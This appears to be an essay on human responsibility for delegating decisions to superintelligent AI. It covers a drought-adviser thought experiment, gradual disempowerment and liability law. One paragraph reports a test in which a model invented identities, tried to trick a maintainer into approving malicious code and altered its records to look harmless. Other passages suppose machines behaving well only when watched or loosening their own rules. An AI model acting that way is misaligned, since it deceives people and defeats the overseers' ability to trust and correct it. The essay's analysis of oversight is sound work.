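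People reviewing a superhuman machine's decisions would be like small children judging an adult. They would probably defer to the machine, because people built it to judge better than they could. A complete record of its reasoning would not help them if it took several lifetimes to read.

Rubin's main target was the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky accept that nobody will be able to predict exactly what a superhuman machine will do. They compare it with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not have predicted its moves, because a program limited to moves they would have chosen could not have beaten him. But they had good reason to expect that its moves would tend to win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that engineers should verify what a machine is trying to achieve, since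 they can't check everything it might do. They add that engineers can't rely on hope and need a procedure that would approve a machine only if it was safe.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not want to give the machine a fixed copy of present-day morality. If Archimedes had built a long-lasting mind with the morals of ancient Greece, it would have gone on accepting slavery, and people today presumably have moral blind spots too. They ask how a machine built by Archimedes could have come to recognise later moral changes as progress, but leave the question open.

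The comparison with chess answers part of Rubin's argument, because people can trust a process without following each step if they can recognise a good result. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can recognise checkmate, but moral questions have no agreed equivalent. The story of Archimedes seems to support Rubin, since many Greeks would have thought that a machine calling for the end of slavery was broken. But some Greeks did argue that slavery was unjust, and the machine might have persuaded others. A moral superior can sometimes teach, as Rubin's comparison with children ought to have suggested. However, a machine clever enough to explain a true moral discovery could probably also persuade people of a false one.

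Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman responded to Rubin in the same issue of The New Atlantis with *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*. They shared his doubts but put more weight on the difficulty of moral choices. Yudkowsky had written in 2001 that a friendly machine would do what people asked unless this hurt somebody else. Keiper and Schulman imagine a robot babysitter looking after a boy who asks for ice cream. The robot has to weigh the boy's health, his parents' wishes and how sad he is today. If he wants to climb a tree, it has to weigh the risk of broken bones against the good that taking risks does for children. Better predictions would help it work out what might happen, but not how much each result matters.

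Keiper and Schulman's objection to building robot babysitters is too demanding, because human babysitters manage without settling the philosophy of childhood. Their argument about weighing considerations is stronger. However well a machine predicts, somebody has to decide what it should consider and how much each consideration should matter, and other people can ask that person to defend the decision.

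### An adviser nobody can check

Suppose a country expects ten years of drought and its government asks a superintelligent adviser how to prevent famine. The adviser produces a plan with millions of connected instructions about reservoirs, crops, ports and prices. One instruction is to flood a valley where 20,000 people live. Officials study the plan for a month and can't work out why the valley must be flooded, but the cabinet adopts the plan anyway.

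The adviser has no legal powers, so a minister signs the order. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes a milder case, in which recruiters and credit officers approve every decision after a machine has ranked the options and filtered the evidence. A recruiter who doubted the ranking could at least read the rejected applications, but the minister could not judge the plan however long she studied it.

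A minister who can't follow the adviser's plan can still explain why she deferred to it. Suppose the officials' best plan has a 20% chance of ending in a famine that kills 100,000 people, and the adviser's plan has a 5% chance. The expected toll is 20,000 deaths under the officials' plan and 5,000 under the adviser's. If these figures are right, a minister who rejected the adviser's plan because she couldn't follow it would also have a lot to explain.

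She is also answerable for what the government asked the adviser to do. An instruction to prevent famine leaves open how many homes the country is willing to lose for each life it saves. If nobody told the adviser that homes matter, the officials' carelessness may be partly why the valley is under water.

People will also ask where the 5% came from. Suppose the adviser's last 60 plans all worked. If its real failure rate were 5%, the chance of 60 successes in a row would be

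0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so the record is fairly good evidence that the rate is no higher than that. But the officials were able to judge those 60 plans, which were probably easier. A machine could also behave well only while people were watching, or hide its failures. Fourie describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had not yet released. The model invented several identities, tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code and, when someone challenged it, altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Officials who rely on a machine's record therefore have to show that the machine could not have tampered with it.

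People who get a drought plan from a machine could ask a second machine to check it. If each machine misses a fatal flaw 5% of the time, and they err independently, both will miss it only 0.25% of the time. But Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects most AI agents that work on law to rely on a handful of underlying models and so share the same faults. If machines that advise on drought also share faults, both might miss the flaw nearly 5% of the time.

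The minister also needs to know when to stop the plan, and this is where Rubin's argument causes practical trouble. Suppose the harvest falls in the first year. This might be a mistake, or a sacrifice that the adviser had good reasons for. Imagine 1,000 plans like this one, of which 50 are bad:

| | Harvest falls in the first year | Harvest does not fall |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad plans** | 45 | 5 |
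| **Good plans** | 285 | 665 |

The harvest falls under 330 plans, and 45 of those are bad, so a poor harvest raises the chance that the plan is bad from 5% to about 14%. The officials then have reason to look harder, though the plan is still probably good. Rubin would be completely right only if harvests fell equally often under good and bad plans, because a poor harvest would then leave the chance of a bad plan at 5%.

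The officials can learn more by making the adviser predict the harvest. Suppose the harvest falls well short of the prediction under 45 of the bad plans but only 19 of the good ones. Such a shortfall then means a 70% chance that the plan is bad. The officials can check for a shortfall by weighing the grain, even if they don't understand the reasoning behind the forecast.

The power to stop does little good once the harm is permanent, so the cabinet should put off the flooding for as long as it can. Somebody must also be willing to use that power. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that an official who overrides a machine will be blamed if the override goes wrong, and so will prefer to let the machine take the blame for hard decisions. A government that wants its officials to use their judgement has to protect those who override the adviser in good faith.

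A family from the valley will still ask why the plan needed their home, and nobody in the government can tell them. The government has only one country to try the plan on, and the family never agreed to it. Doctors also give general anaesthetics without fully understanding how they work, but they have the experience of millions of operations, and their patients normally consent.

The government could refuse to carry out any instruction that seriously harms particular people unless the adviser gives a reason that a person can check. If this raised the chance of famine from 5% to 7%, an average of 2,000 more people would die, and the minister would have to defend that to the people who might starve. Reasonable governments could choose either way. But if the minister's government floods the valley without such a reason, she can't pass the family's question on to the adviser, because she decided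 to act before anyone could answer it.

### Many reasonable delegations

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, considers what would happen if nearly every institution delegated nearly everything to machines. It argues that economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because both have depended on people. Employers need workers, who can strike or leave, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If machines did the work and the fighting, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want. Cultures might drift in the same way if machines produced most of what people read and watched.

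These changes could reinforce each other. Companies run mostly by machines could spend their profits on political influence, and the resulting laws could favour more automation. People could permanently lose their influence through decisions that each seemed sensible at the time, even if no machine rebelled.

A rough calculation shows how quickly small losses add up. Suppose each delegation improves some service and reduces people's influence over their society by 1%. After 300 delegations, the share of their original influence that remains is

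0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Nobody can measure influence so exactly, but it is hard to say who answers for the missing 95%. A hospital manager can truthfully say that her decision gave up only 1%, and that her patients would have died if she had kept using worse diagnosticians. Her defence is better than that of Glover's bandits, who had no good reason to take even one bean from each bowl. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a harmful set of acts, but even by that standard the manager may not have acted wrongly if refusing would have done more harm.

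People who can see and limit the total amount of delegation bear more responsibility. A company that sells the same AI adviser to a hundred governments knows how widely it is used, while its customers may not. A legislature can reserve certain decisions for people, or make every permission to delegate expire unless legislators vote to renew it. If nobody has the job of monitoring total delegation, those who could have created that job may be at fault, just as Held thought strangers on a train could be at fault for failing to organise.

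The legislature may be delegating too. Kolt mentions a Brazilian city that used AI to draft a law in 2023, and plans in the United Arab Emirates to do the same for national laws. If AI agents helped to write and enforce the rules for AI agents, they could loosen those rules. Competition would also make limits harder to keep. In 2011 Keiper and Schulman expected that armies might come to see human approval of each attack as an unacceptable delay. It would be safest to set the limits while the people setting them still do most of their own work.

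Kulveit and colleagues may underestimate how well institutions can treat people they don't need. Retired people do little paid work, but many democracies look after them because they vote. Votes could protect everyone else in the same way, as long as officials and soldiers still carry out election results. If machines have replaced them, the protection depends on whoever controls the machines.

### When a machine knows what people will do

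*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, an online essay, argues that a superintelligence would not end human agency simply by knowing people very well. It compares a superintelligence with physics. The physical world already carries out everything a person does, and on a determinist view it fixes everything too, yet she is still the one who acts. According to the essay, agency requires that she influence her own actions, and she can still do so when something else knows about an action beforehand or performs it for her.

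A decision still seems to depend on the person making it, even when a machine predicts it correctly. Suppose a machine correctly predicts, from how an engineer reasons, that she will turn down a job. If her reasons had led her to accept, it would have predicted that instead. The situation changes if the machine tells her its prediction. A person who always did the opposite of what she heard would falsify any prediction the machine announced. To predict her correctly, it would have to keep quiet or say whatever would make her do what it wanted. In the second case, it would be steering her as well as predicting her.

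The essay recognises that the same person could turn out very differently depending on what happens to her, and that a superintelligence could arrange what happens and, unlike physics, might have plans for her. To tell which decisions are really hers, it proposes considering every life story she could have and discarding those in which something rewrites her brain or swindles her. Her decisions in the remaining stories, taken together, show what she would legitimately choose. A superintelligence could carry out that choice but could not make it for her, because with too much help the choice would no longer be hers. People would therefore still be needed to work out what people want.

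The idea is ingenious but would be difficult to use. Someone has to decide which stories to discard, and the essay leaves this mostly to the versions of the person within the stories. These versions may disagree. If she converts to a religion, she might call the conversion growth in one story and manipulation in another where she later leaves the religion. Presumably only a superintelligence could examine so many lives, and nobody could check its work, so everyone would be in the same position as the minister with her plan.

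If the engineer's neighbours asked why she had wanted the machine built, she could give no reasons, because she had never thought about it. She could tell them only that a computer had worked out that she would want it. Whoever set the computer its task has to answer for the result, just as an executor who guesses what a dead woman would have wanted has to answer for the guess.

One reader of the essay objected that people would defer to the machine and never develop or keep the skill of deciding. The author replied that the essay was meant to answer the claim that people would naturally become unnecessary, and that they could still form and express decisions in such a world. That may be true, but people can forget how to make a decision that is still open to them. A judge who signs machine-drafted rulings for twenty years can still legally reject one, but she may no longer be able to tell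 which one she should reject. Danaher, who wants to delegate some choices, counts this loss of practice among the drawbacks.

People who let the skill of judging a machine lapse are in some ways like John, who threw away the treadmill's manual. They may be unable to judge the machine when it matters, but they are answerable for letting that happen. A government that wants to keep the power to overrule its machine adviser needs engineers who run the reservoirs themselves for a few weeks every year, even if the machine would run them better.

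### Sovereignty and the law in 2026

In late November 2026, Axios reported that some people at Anthropic thought sufficiently advanced AI might eventually take over some decisions from humans. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will". He wrote that society must not give up its legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. Six days later, Marshall (2026) wrote in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* that the world was approaching a point where key decisions could pass from humans to machines.

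People who hand decisions to machines can lose the authority to make decisions, or the ability to make them well. "Free will" is a confusing name for what is at stake, because giving a machine a job doesn't change whether people have free will. Castro separates the question of whether machines should govern people from whether people should let machines do more of their work and decision-making. Amodei clearly answers the question about government. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, a society could firmly refuse to let machines govern it and still lose control by giving them one job after another.

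Lawyers have begun to consider who would be liable as decisions pass to machines. Kolt describes a start-up founder who instructs a team of AI agents and then leaves them alone. One collects data from websites, perhaps against their terms of use, and another may mislead investors with its forecasts. The agents are not legal persons, and it may be difficult to hold the founder liable for what they did by themselves. A court could order someone to switch off an agent or confiscate its money, but the threat of this might not deter the agent, and if it were cleverer than any human, people might be unable to enforce the order.

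Kolt is therefore interested in designing agents to obey the law, though he admits it would be hard to make them treat it as a duty rather than an obstacle to get around. He also warns that machines could write laws faster than people could learn them, or in forms people could not understand. It would be unfair to punish anyone for breaking such laws.

Fourie suggests separating legal agency from moral agency. Companies can sign contracts and pay damages whether or not they have consciences, and courts might one day treat an AI system in a similar way without deciding whether it is morally responsible for anything. This could help victims get compensation, but it could also shield the system's makers from liability. Suppose a company put $1 million in a machine's account and the law made the machine alone liable. If the machine then did $1 billion of damage, $999 million of it would go uncompensated,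 and the company would lose only its $1 million. Such a law would have to keep the makers liable for the rest or make them buy enough insurance to cover it.

Governments could also require a named person to sign for the release of each powerful system, as licensed engineers sign off on drawings. If the engineer takes the job, she may one day be that person, approving code that machines wrote and other machines tested. She could not honestly certify that she had checked all the code, but if her employer had left her free to refuse, she could certify that she had examined the safety evidence and that people could still shut the system down. Without that freedom, her signature would mean very little, and the people who made her sign would have to answer for the release.
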